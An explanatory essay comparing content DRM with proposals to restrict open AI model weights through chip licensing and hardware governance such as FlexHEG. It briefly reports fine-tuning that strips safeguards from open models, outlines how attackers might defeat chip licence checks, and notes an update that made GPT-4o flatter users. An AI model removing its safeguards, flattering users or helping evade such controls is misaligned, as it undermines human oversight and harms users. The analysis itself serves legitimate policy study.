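# Why blocking computation on public AI weights differs from protecting encrypted content

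## How content protection works and what published weights are

Digital rights management (DRM) is a set of techniques for selling films, music and books in encrypted form. The seller releases the decryption key only to devices that enforce the seller's rules, such as a two-day limit on a rental. Streaming services, Blu-ray discs and pay television all use versions of it.

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, as ordinary unencrypted files that anyone can download. If a public model turns out to be dangerous, could governments or chip makers stop computers from running it, roughly as a Blu-ray player will not play a disc without the right keys? The answer depends on how DRM systems withhold and release keys, and on what a computer does with a file of weights.

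### One film, from studio to screen

PlayReady, the DRM system that Microsoft licenses to video services and device makers, is a convenient example of content protection. Microsoft's *Simple End to End System* describes the full process. The service starts with an unencrypted film and generates a content key, a secret number used to encrypt and decrypt the film. The sample messages in Microsoft's *PlayReady License Server* specify a 16-byte key and the standard AES cipher. The service also gives the key a public label, the KeyID. It stores the key in its own database and puts the KeyID in the header of the encrypted file, where anyone can read it.

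From then on, nobody has to guard the file. A viewer can copy it for a friend, but the friend still needs a licence, which works only on one device or one registered group of devices.

When the viewer logs in and starts the film, the player reads the header, finds a KeyID for which it has no key, and sends a request to the licence server. The server checks the account and may refuse the request, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as lower picture quality for a cheaper subscription. If it approves, the server looks up the content key that matches the KeyID and returns a licence containing that key in protected form and a list of what the player may do with it. The player stores the licence on the device, or only in memory if the service requires it to be deleted when the player closes.

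Rules kept on a server can be changed after the player and the file have been distributed. Erickson and Mulligan, in *The Technical and Legal Dangers of Code-Based Fair Use Enforcement*, point out that rules built into the player or the file stay fixed after distribution. Most modern systems therefore manage the rules separately from both.

The film has to be decrypted at some point, or nobody could watch it. In a web browser, a content decryption module does this. Websites reach the module through a common interface defined in *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a working draft from W3C, the web's main standards body. Under the draft, a key becomes unusable when its licence expires or when another condition is not met, such as copy protection on the cable to the screen. The draft advises services to encrypt two resolutions under separate keys if their rules differ, so that they can enforce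 each set independently.

Stronger designs decrypt inside a protected path, a part of the hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. The hardware version in Microsoft's *PlayReady DRM* protects the keys and the decrypted video, before and after decompression, and can always identify the output in use. A camera in front of the screen can still record the picture, and Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) concede in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* that no technology can entirely prevent that kind of copying.

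Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, an analysis of file sharing by four Microsoft employees, boil the work of the DRM client (the software or device at the viewer's end) down to four duties:

- The client must stop the user from removing the encryption and sending the file to someone else.
- It must stop the user from cloning the client to run on another machine.
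- It must obey the rules in the licence.
- It must stop the user from separating those rules from the content.

Designers of content protection systems assume that attackers will subvert some clients, and they focus on how many others each break exposes. In a design they call "break-once, break-everywhere", a method that breaks one client works on every client of the same type. PlayReady defends against this by giving customers different executable files and different keys, which, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, greatly reduces the danger of a global break.

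### Revocation and repair

A protection system designed on the assumption that it will be broken needs a way to recover. The two tools are revocation, which shuts out a compromised device, and renewability, the ability to repair the system after deployment with new keys or updated software.

The DVD's protection, the Content Scramble System (CSS), put all the security in the player, and it did not change after sale. The designers intended new discs not to play on the players of any manufacturer whose keys had leaked, but weak cryptography let attackers get around this. Kocher and colleagues observed that by 2003 nobody could repair CSS without making every DVD player in use obsolete. They doubted that the lockout would have worked even with sound cryptography, because consumers would not have tolerated a major manufacturer's players being unable to play new discs.

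Revocation is central to the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs. The *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012), one of a series of specifications from the licensing body AACS LA, covers the disc. A title key encrypts the film, and a media key unlocks the title key. The disc carries a media key block, a table of encrypted entries from which each licensed player computes the media key with the secret device keys its manufacturer installed.

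Revocation works by changing that table. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) describes the method, which arranges all players as the leaves of a tree in which every node has a key. Each player can compute every key in the tree except those on the path from its own leaf up to the root. Suppose a tree has four players and attackers extract player 3's keys. On new discs, AACS LA encrypts the media key under player 3's leaf key. Players 1, 2 and 4 can compute that key and so can still play the discs, but player 3 cannot.

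If keys leak from both players 3 and 4, AACS LA can block the pair with one entry under their shared parent node. If keys leak from players 1 and 3, it needs two entries, because those players are in different halves of the tree and each half has a separate set of keys.

The real tree uses 31-bit device numbers, enough for about two billion players. AACS LA gives an average of 1.28 encryptions per revocation, at 16 bytes each, so revoking a thousand scattered players would add only about 20 kilobytes of key data to a disc.

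By early 2007, attackers had extracted a set of keys from PC playback programs and could use them to decrypt every disc then on sale. *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, explains that simple revocation was unattractive because it would have stopped the programs from working for honest customers too. AACS LA instead announced that it was expiring the old keys in cooperation with the manufacturers, and that owners could get new ones through an online update.

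According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007), owners had about three months to install the update. After that, a new disc would permanently disable the old software for every high-definition film, including those they already owned. This probably worked through a feature in the specification that lets discs carry a list of revoked playback programs. The disc drive copies the newest list into its permanent memory.

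New keys alone would not have helped for long, because attackers could have repeated the same analysis on the updated program. The manufacturers also had to restructure the software, and Princeton CITP thought this explained the delay of several months. It guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract the next set of keys, and argued that if that interval is short enough, the licensing body gains little by continuing to issue repairs.

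An online service can cut off a compromised client more directly, because each new title needs a new licence. Microsoft controls the certificates that let a PlayReady device play content, and Microsoft's *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority* reserves the right to revoke them. Licence requests and replies also carry version numbers and updates for lists of revoked components. After revocation, the user must install a new client to obtain licences for new files. In both PlayReady and AACS, revocation limits future access but does not affect films that someone has already decrypted and copied.

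### Tying a key to approved software

A licence server can use a login to identify the account requesting a key, but not the program that will handle it. A modified player could save the decrypted film to disk. Trusted computing addresses this with a security chip, or an isolated part of the main processor, that keeps a tamper-resistant record of the software the machine has loaded. Erickson and Mulligan treat it as the layer that makes DRM rules dependable, because a rule offers little protection if the user can replace the program that interprets it.

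The record builds up as the machine starts. Before each program runs, the one before it computes a hash of it, a short number that in practice changes if anyone alters even one bit of the program. The chip then folds that hash into a register:

new register value = H(old register value, hash of the next program)

Here H is a hash function. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every program in the chain and on their order.

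Attestation lets another party check this record. The licence server sends the device a fresh random number, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The chip signs that number together with the register value, using a private key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to genuine hardware. If the register value matches that of approved software, the server sends the content key, encrypted so that only this device can recover it.

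Sealed storage protects the key afterwards. The chip encrypts the content key and will decrypt it only when the register holds the same value as it did at encryption. If the owner patches the player to skip the copy restrictions, the player's hash changes, the register holds a different value, and the chip will not decrypt the key.

A legitimate software update has the same effect, so the vendor has to seal the key again or have the server resend it. Attestation also identifies the software without showing that it is free of bugs. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved player may leave the register at the value the server checks for.

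### Weights and what a computer does with them

Model weights are arrays of numbers, most of them two-dimensional tables, or matrices. A basic layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and produces a new list y:

y = Wx

A layer with four weights is small enough to work by hand. Let the top row of W be 2 and −1, the bottom row 0.5 and 3, and let the input x be the pair (4, 1). Each row yields one output:

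y₁ = 2 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 7

y₂ = 0.5 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 5

That takes four multiplications and two additions. Large models have many layers with far bigger matrices, and they apply other simple functions between the layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying one input list by a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 17 million multiplications, each the same kind of step as 2 × 4.

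Any general-purpose processor can do this arithmetic, because multiplication and addition are among its basic instructions. With enough memory, a graphics chip and a laptop's main processor can both run the same model, but the graphics chip is faster because it does more of these operations at once. Their results match apart from small rounding differences. The arithmetic needs no key, and the processor doesn't have to identify what the numbers represent. Computer graphics and weather forecasting use the same matrix multiplication.

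Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. A language model converts the user's text into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers, and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes some or all of the weights. In the small example, changing the 2 to 2.1 moves the first output from 7 to 7.4. In a real model, training makes many such adjustments until the model behaves more as the trainer wants.

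Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of the original 16. A weight of 0.4873 might become 0.5. The model then needs less memory and usually loses some accuracy.

File formats determine how the numbers are stored on disk. A file in the common safetensors format starts with an index of each array's name, shape and number type, followed by the raw numbers. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the weights, often quantised, with the settings and vocabulary the program needs. Free tools convert many models from one format to the other.

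### What publication involves

To publish a model, a developer uploads these files to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, usually with a licence that lets others use, alter and redistribute them. Some developers attach conditions. Unlike a PlayReady licence, this licence is a legal document that contains no key, and the files work whether or not the user has read it.

One well-documented case is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. This figure overstates the number of people downloading the model, since one organisation's servers may fetch the same files many times. It also excludes copies that users share with each other outside the site.

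People who download a model often modify it and publish the result, so a single release can lead to many successive versions across several jurisdictions. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights to catch harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can easily switch it off. Safeguards trained into the weights take more work to remove. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove them from any model, and that defences can at most make this onerous.

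A published model differs most from one that stays on its developer's servers in being harder to recall. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published. A developer or hosting site can take down a model's files, which makes them considerably harder to find, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

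## The case that a block has nothing left to withhold

Sceptics of blocking public weights point out that the files already work. A DRM system controls a film by withholding the key, so unauthorised devices can't play it. But a person who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from anyone. To stop them, a government or chip maker would have to make that person's device, and every other device that might run the model, refuse to run a file it can read.

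Most of the reasoning behind this view comes from arguments about films and music in the early 2000s. Applying it to AI model weights is an inference.

### Withholding and suppressing

Writing rules for how a film may be used achieves little by itself. Erickson and Mulligan note that the seller will usually also have to encrypt the film, so that a viewer who leaves the protected environment to escape the rules also loses access to the film.

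Encryption controls a film by withholding, since a device can do nothing with the film until someone supplies the key. A block on public AI weights has to control by suppressing, which means stopping a device from running a computation it can already perform.

A block on a public model works only on devices that enforce it, whereas encryption also protects a film on devices that ignore the rules. If 1% of a million computers, or 10,000, ignore the rules, they will display an encrypted film as noise unless somebody breaks the protection. But they can run a public model as usual, without their owners having to break anything, even if the other 990,000 refuse to run it.

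Withholding content through DRM was already hard, for a reason the writer Cory Doctorow explained in *DRM talk for HP research* (2005). When a shopper sends a card number to an online store, encryption keeps it from a third party, the attacker. DRM involves only two parties because the attacker is also the intended recipient, so the seller has to give the viewer a film while also keeping it from them.

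In *Privacy-DRM*, Böhme and Pfitzmann (2009) describe the usual solution, which is for the seller to set up a protected area inside the customer's own machine. They think this is infeasible on a freely programmable computer, because the lower layers of the system can always reach the data that the upper layers are using. The stronger designs therefore rely on special hardware.

A protected area for a film only has to enclose the film's path from decryption to the screen. Public weights and the programs that run them are already outside any protected area, so to block a model, the area would have to enclose every place on the machine where the multiplication could happen, which is more or less the whole machine.

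The publisher could encrypt later versions, but it may not want to, and it can't encrypt the copies already on users' disks. A studio accepts the cost and nuisance of DRM because it sells films. A developer that has licensed everyone to copy and alter a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, is unlikely to help stop the copies. In DRM, the content's owner sets the rules and holds the keys, whereas the demand for a block would more likely come from a government, which has no key to the file and no contract with the person running it.

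### From one leak to everyone

Even with a key to withhold, the film industry could not keep unencrypted copies from circulating. Biddle and colleagues gave the best-known explanation in 2002. They used the word "darknet" for all the means by which people share digital files, from discs passed between friends to peer-to-peer networks, and they built their analysis on three assumptions:

- Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed object in a form that permits copying.
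- Users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them.
- High-bandwidth channels connect the users.

They used "widely distributed" to mean sold or given to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. They excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold.

If the assumptions are right, a protection system can work on nearly every device and still fail, because one expert can break one player and share an unprotected file for everybody else to download. Often nobody had to break a player, because insiders leaked the movie. *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (Byers, Cranor and colleagues, 2003) judged consumer copying of DVDs a relatively minor factor compared with such leaks. *If Piracy Is the Problem, Is DRM the Answer?* (Haber, Horne and colleagues, 2003) concluded that DRM's content protection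 was not effective against piracy with then-current or foreseeable technology. EFF (2003), a digital-rights group, took the same view.

According to Biddle and colleagues, a darknet needs a way to put files in, a network to carry them, devices that can play them, a search tool, and storage. DRM tries to prevent or delay the first of these. Lawsuits had mostly targeted search, such as the central index of users' files kept by Napster, the first big music-sharing service.

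The developer of a public model chooses to release the file, and a hosting site openly provides the network, search and storage. If a government later ordered the site to delete the model, users would still have the copies on their disks, as they did after the attack on Napster's index. The only remaining place to block the model is the devices that run it.

The leak argument assumes that copies can spread easily between users, a condition that people who cite the paper tend to skip. Biddle and colleagues say that even a weak DRM system is highly effective if users are in small, isolated groups, because a break in one group doesn't reach the rest. Slow connections have a similar effect. In 2002 most users of file-sharing networks still had 56-kilobit modems, and only the very determined downloaded films.

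The size of a model does little to slow its spread in this way over a fast connection. A model with 120 billion weights stored at 4 bits each fills 60 gigabytes, which would take about 99 days to download over one of those modems but takes 80 minutes over a 100-megabit connection. On isolation, the paper expected sharing among friends to work very well for popular titles even if the courts closed every public index, because social groups overlap and a few enthusiasts carry files between them.

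Software companies had also tried tying a program to one licensed machine. Biddle and colleagues considered this easier than protecting a film. The program can contain its own check, which only has to resist tampering, while a film player also has to hide keys. Even so, attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

Weights are in a weaker position than either, because they contain no program that could make such a check, and the user chooses the program that runs them.

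### The leaked copy as the closer analogue

Public AI weights are more like a leaked, unencrypted copy of a film than an encrypted one. People who compare a block on AI models to DRM usually have the encrypted film in mind.

| | Encrypted film | Leaked, unencrypted copy | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a device needs | A content key and an approved player | Any player program | Any inference program and enough memory |
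| What an uncooperative device produces | Noise | The film | The model's outputs |
| Where readable copies come from | Nowhere, until someone breaks a player | A broken player or an insider | The developer |
| Effect of revoking a device's keys | The device cannot open new titles | None | None, since there are no keys |
| What users can change | Nothing useful without the key | Compression, cropping, file format | Fine-tuning, quantisation, file format |
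| What a block requires | Refusing to issue a key | Making devices recognise and refuse the film | Making devices recognise and refuse the model |

Revocation, the strongest tool in the Blu-ray system, has no effect for the last two columns. Even for encrypted films, it protects only new releases, which Böhme and Pfitzmann connect with films losing commercial value as they age. With a dangerous model, the worry is the release that is already out, and its danger may not fade as a film's commercial value does.

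They met a version of this problem in their paper when they considered whether DRM could protect personal data, such as bank details, after a person gives it to a company. They doubted it partly because personal data, unlike films, may not lose value with time, and an old indiscretion may hurt more than a recent one. They concluded that even a secure DRM system for media, if one existed, would not meet all the essential requirements for personal data.

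The leaked film is still an imperfect analogue. Sharing it is usually illegal, but people may lawfully use and redistribute public weights unless a law or the licence forbids it, and many have built products on them. People can also alter the weights freely as long as the outputs stay useful, whereas a pirated film is worth having only while it resembles the original. Both differences make weights harder to suppress than a film. However, running a large model takes far more hardware than playing a film, which makes weights easier to suppress in that respect.

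### Detectors in the device

The entertainment industry proposed dealing with leaked copies by having devices detect them. The publisher would hide a watermark in each song or film, and a player or computer that found the mark would refuse to copy the file or would demand a licence before playing it. This device-side policing is the part of DRM that a block on public weights would repeat.

Biddle and colleagues thought watermark detectors would fail, first of all for commercial reasons. A computer with ordinary DRM can still play everything it could play before, including pirated files, and can also open the protected films its owner buys. A watermark detector only restricts what the machine can play, so a customer choosing between two otherwise equal machines has good reason to buy the one without it.

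They therefore expected detectors to spread only if legislation required them, as a bill from US senator Fritz Hollings would have done. In a post on their paper, the blog Freedom to Tinker objected that the bill would have regulated many harmless devices. A graphics chip that blocks certain models has the same disadvantage with buyers, since a rival chip without the block does everything it does and also runs those models.

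Even if the law required detectors, they would need a watermark that survives tampering, and Biddle and colleagues knew of none that simple changes to the file could not remove or make unreadable. Designers could make the mark harder to remove, but the number of possible distortions the detector has to search through soon becomes unmanageable. Detectors also need a secret key to find the mark, and typically they all share one, so the same key is in millions of homes. Once someone extracts it, attackers can use it to build removal tools, which the darknet distributes as efficiently as films.

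The owner of a personal computer can also replace any software detector, even one in the operating system, with a program that doesn't look for marks. A detector in a sound or video card is much harder to remove, but the manufacturer can't easily change it either. Biddle and colleagues expected such hardware to be ineffective "within days of deployment", while customers expect a card to last for years. Making the public buy new cards each time someone defeated the detector would be intrusive and, in their view, impractical.

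Their predictions, made in 2002, held up over the next several years. In 2009, Böhme and Pfitzmann wrote that they knew of no watermarking scheme that had withstood the attacks in a public challenge, even though the organisers had made the contests harder for attackers than real life would be.

They mention one form of device-side policing that manufacturers did adopt, in which devices such as scanners check for protection marks on banknotes and will not digitise notes that have them. Conditions for this are unusually favourable. The issuer controls the design and can mark every note before anyone receives one. A forger cannot change the design much without spoiling the forgery, and hardly any honest customers miss being able to scan money. By contrast, the developer of a public model may never have marked the weights, and a user can alter them without losing anything that made them useful.

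### Block-lists, allow-lists and draconian DRM

A watermark detector enforces a block-list, so it refuses listed items and lets through everything else, including the unfamiliar files an attacker can produce at will. An allow-list would refuse those files because it permits only listed items.

The simplest block-list is a list of file hashes. Suppose a government puts the hash of a dangerous model on the list and sends the list to every computer. A user then changes a single weight from 0.4873 to 0.4874. The model behaves as before, but the file's new hash is not on the list, so the computer runs it. Better tests than an exact hash exist, and whether any of them holds up against a determined user is a separate question. But with any block-list, the computer runs the model whenever the test fails to recognise it.

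If the computer runs only models on an allow-list of approved models, it blocks the altered file, and the user has to forge an approval instead of just changing the file. But a student who makes the same tiny change to an approved, harmless model can't run it either. Every fine-tuned or quantised version needs a new approval, as does every model that a laboratory or hobbyist trains from scratch.

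For films, the strictest form of allow-list is called draconian DRM, in which devices process only managed content. Such a device would not play the leaked copy or any other file without a valid licence, including a family's home video, until someone with authority approved it.

Draconian DRM for AI would have to be even broader. A film player handles only films, but a processor multiplies matrices without identifying what they represent. An allow-list of models would therefore block only users who identify their weights as a model. Anyone could evade it by loading the same weights into their own program and labeling it as something else.

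To close that gap, the device would also need an allow-list of programs. Users could still get around it, because many legitimate programs carry out instructions that the user supplies. The four-weight layer from the earlier example fits in a spreadsheet, with one formula for each output. A large model would run very poorly in a spreadsheet, but it would run much better in a programming language such as Python, which many people need for ordinary work. The device would have to block such tools or monitor what people do with them.

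### The computer that runs every program except one

By this point the block has become a restriction on computers in general, which is the subject of *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011). Doctorow begins with how legislators ordinarily judge a technical rule. People may disagree about the evidence for banning hands-free phones from cars, but everyone accepts that a car without the phone is still a car. Bank robbers use wheels to get away, but nobody would propose redesigning the wheel to stop them, because nobody knows how to make one that works for everyone else and fails for robbers.

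Doctorow argues that a computer, though complicated like a car, is more like a wheel because a regulator can't remove its features one at a time. A manufacturer can't leave out spreadsheets, for example, because the same machine can run any program that someone writes for it. He says nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one that a company dislikes or a law forbids.

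Manufacturers can build an ordinary computer with a second program that watches the first and shuts it down. Doctorow says the same of games consoles and other "appliances", and calls an appliance "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". The watching program has to be hidden from the owner or hard to remove, since otherwise the owner would delete it. His best example is the software Sony put on six million music CDs. It secretly installed itself, stopped attempts to read the sound files, and made the computer misreport which programs were running.

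Doctorow (2018) returned to the argument seven years later in *The war on general purpose computers is the war on science*. He predicts that every policy problem will eventually involve a computer, and that a legislator will then insist on a computer that runs every program except the one causing the trouble. Laws then make it a crime to circumvent the program that enforces this restriction or to point out its defects. Companies use the same locks to keep customers from buying other firms' printer ink and spare parts, and security researchers risk prosecution for examining the machines.

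This argument combines two claims. The first is an engineering claim that the machine can still run a forbidden program and only a guard prevents it. That seems right, and it means that a single way past the guard is enough to restore that ability in full. The second is that the guard is bad because it works against the owner and can hide security flaws. Someone who believed that a particular model could help kill thousands of people might accept the first claim and still want the guard. Doctorow himself calls copyright a trivial cause and expects other industries and interests to bring weightier grievances against the general-purpose computer.

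The engineering claim also doesn't settle how well a guard can work. He describes Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console that updates its own built-in software when it can and disables itself if it detects tampering. This partly answers the objection that manufacturers cannot repair hardware after sale. A detector in a 2002 sound card could not be changed, but a device that must connect regularly to keep working can receive new rules if its maker designed it to do so before selling it.

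### Control of the file and control of the chip

The sceptical argument succeeds against any scheme that works through the file, because nobody can make a public model depend on a secret again.

Even though the weights are public, someone may still be able to make the chip depend on a permission that can be withheld. The film industry's detectors had to find a particular film among everything else a computer handled, and most of the objections from Biddle and colleagues are to that search. A chip operating licence involves no search. It is an expiring permission without which the chip slows down or stops whatever it is running. The issuer can withhold use of the processor, so the argument that there is nothing left to withhold does not apply, although Doctorow's complaint about machines that obey someone other than their owner applies fully.

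AI models also differ most from pirated films in the hardware they need. Biddle and colleagues listed "ubiquitous rendering devices" among the things a darknet needs, and every home had one for music and films. The 60-gigabyte model from the earlier calculation will not fit in the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits easily. For models of that size, the comparison with a leaked film remains close, and the sceptics' case is strongest.

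## The case for controlling the chip, whatever it runs

Supporters of hardware control accept that nobody can recall published weights. They would instead control the processor, which people can't copy and only a few companies can make. With a chip operating licence, they would not have to recognise forbidden models, because an unlicensed chip would run every model badly.

The nearest precedent in content protection is software tied to one licensed machine. According to Biddle and colleagues, the tie is strong only if the code that checks the machine's identity is hard to patch and the user cannot fake that identity, for instance by changing a network driver to report a false address.

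Neither condition requires a secret, which limits what an attacker gains. Keys taken from one Blu-ray player can decrypt discs on any computer. A chip, by contrast, can check a licence with the issuer's public key, so an attacker learns nothing useful by extracting that key. The attacker has to alter the chip itself, which removes the restriction from that chip only.

The schemes, all of which attackers had broken by 2002, were programs on ordinary computers, so an attacker could edit the check and share the edited copy. Building the check into the chip prevents that easy attack, but a flaw in the checking logic would still be in every chip of the same design.

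### An operating licence, step by step

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the basic design, which they call offline licensing:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a device number and the licence issuer's public key, both in memory that nobody can change later. If the chip must also prove its identity to a distant server, it needs a private key of its own.
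2. The issuer writes a licence containing the device number, a serial number and an allowance of work, and signs it with the issuer's private key.
3. The chip checks the signature and the device number, and rejects a licence it has already used.
4. A meter on the chip subtracts from the allowance as the chip works.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner loads a new licence.

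The signature prevents the owner from forging a licence, the device number prevents one licence from working on more than one chip, and the serial number prevents the owner from loading the same licence again.

The meter could count elapsed time, energy, multiplications or data moved to memory. One proposal that O'Gara and colleagues cite favours clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because they are fairly easy to count and harder to falsify. A chip that ticks 1.5 billion times a second completes about 3.9 quadrillion cycles in 30 days of continuous use. A licence for that many cycles would last a month, or longer if the owner switches the chip off at night. The count is the same whether the chip is forecasting weather or running a language model.

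*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which a chip runs at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expires. An answer that had taken ten seconds would then take nearly 17 minutes.

Another design in Ansari's survey, by the researcher James Petrie, places thousands of small checking circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Having so many circuits makes the check harder to remove. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

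Some of the technology for controlling chips is already on sale. Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers, prevents a machine from starting if its built-in software lacks a valid signature. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel's chips.

### Adding rules that can change

A plain licence can only permit or refuse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate system, FlexHEG, that could also apply detailed rules.

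One proposal would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read them and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. It could also sign a statement about the work, for example that a training run used less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.

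If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper detector erases the secret keys. The designers could also have it permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it. They keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The rules are software, and the guarantee processor might have to install an update every three months or else block the chip. Compulsory updates would also let the makers repair chips already in use, but only if software can fix the flaw.

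The chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between could hold the power to set the rules. An owner could also use the system only to prove things to others, without any enforcement.

One possible rule would require a licence only for computations above a certain size. A rule against one particular public model would be much harder to apply, because the guarantee processor would have to recognise that model in the data passing through, even after a user had altered the model.

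Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. According to Ansari, the published work does not yet address how much speed a chip would lose by passing all its traffic through a second processor.

### Open weights on governed chips

Most hardware proposals address training runs and smuggled chips. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) applies hardware controls to public models, and he wants the weights to stay public. He argues that restricting the weights would push users towards unsupervised channels and foreign providers, and would hurt countries that cannot train their own models. By a count he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer graphics chips.

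Gomes would have governments supervise the hardware instead, and he proposes three starting rules:

- **Training logs.** Chips produce a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation.
- **Single instances.** Models trained with roughly as much computation as today's frontier models run only in attested deployments, so that nobody can replicate them without authorisation.
- **Check-ins.** Chips report their compliance at regular intervals. A chip that misses its deadline loses some capability but does not shut down at once.

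Sites without an internet connection could still take part, because a chip can check a licence locally and someone can deliver the next one by hand.

The single-instance rule seems hard to reconcile with Gomes's claim that these rules restrict neither what people train nor how they deploy it. Anyone who has a public model's weights can start another copy, so enforcing the rule would require either weights encrypted from the start or chips that recognise the model. The rule looks incompatible with open release of the most capable models.

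The training logs don't cover inference, and a check-in concerns the state of the chip, not the model on it. Gomes also lists a measure more relevant to public weights, a cap on the computing power available to unattested workloads, though he leaves it out of the starting rules. Under this measure, a user who wanted to run a model with its safeguards removed would have to declare the work or accept the cap.

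### Reach and readiness

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear path to building it. The table lists the ratings most relevant to public weights.

| Mechanism | What it controls | Effect on inference with public weights | Ansari's rating |
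|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's access control | A customer's account | The provider can cut off the customer | Currently deployable |
| Location check | Nothing directly; it locates the chip | None, unless a licence depends on location | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Operating licence enforced in hardware | All work on the chip | Stops or slows it with everything else | Requires R&D |
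| FlexHEG | Whatever the current rules cover | Possible, if the rules extend to inference | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval by several parties | Large training runs | None | Speculative |

Of the mechanisms built into the chip, an operating licence offers the clearest control over a public model, but nobody has a working prototype of one for this purpose. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun at the end of 2026, they would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

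The proposals also focus on a small class of chips. O'Gara and colleagues want to target high-end data-centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. This would spare nearly everyone from the controls, but it would also leave out a laptop that runs a model with 8 billion weights. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that FlexHEG could probably govern only the most compute-intensive AI, because motivated people will always find some chips without it.

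Governments have paid much less attention to inference than to training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a companion survey of controls on inference, covers 20 mechanisms, 15 of which rely on technology that major providers already use. But its ratings assume a cooperative commercial provider, and it treats models running on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage. A person who runs public weights at home is both the user and the provider, so no company can keep records or refuse service.

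### Deciding who may compute

Suppose a hospital uses a data-centre chip to read scans, and a criminal group uses the same kind of chip to run a public model that helps it break into computers. If both licences expire, both chips slow down, because the meter does not detect what they are running. Somebody must therefore decide which people get a licence.

The issuer could refuse a license to everyone who has not passed a check, but that would burden many harmless users. It could instead license everyone by default and refuse renewal for cause. This works well for stolen and smuggled chips, O'Gara and colleagues' main example, because the issuer only has to know that a chip has gone missing. They add that reliable control after sale could reduce the pressure for broader export bans, so that manufacturers could keep selling to countries that smugglers use as transit points.

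A dangerous public model is a harder case, since the person running it may be the chip's lawful owner. The issuer could make every licensee promise not to run that model and refuse to renew the licence of anyone who did. The chip would not have to recognise the model, but the issuer would still have to learn of the breach, perhaps through an inspection or a whistleblower. If the issuer learned of it on the second day of a 30-day licence, the owner could keep using the chip for four more weeks. Shorter licences would reduce that delay, but everyone would have to renew more often.

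A chip whose licence has expired can't run any model at a useful speed, including copies that have been on the owner's disk for years. Revoking a Blu-ray player has a narrower effect, because it doesn't affect films that have already been decrypted.

More detailed rules would not remove the need for judgement. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a computer system for security holes. The computation may be identical whether the user wants to fix the holes or exploit them, and FlexHEG can distinguish two uses only if their computations differ.

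### Objections and replies

Anyone who owns a chip can attack it physically. Ansari sorts attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid paperwork would mostly look for flaws in the software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them. Well-funded criminal or private groups could disturb the chip's voltage as it checks a licence, or measure its power use to extract secrets. Ansari doubts that a circuit of 40,000 transistors leaves enough room for defences against these attacks. States could edit individual circuits in a laboratory, or plant a weakness in a whole production run.

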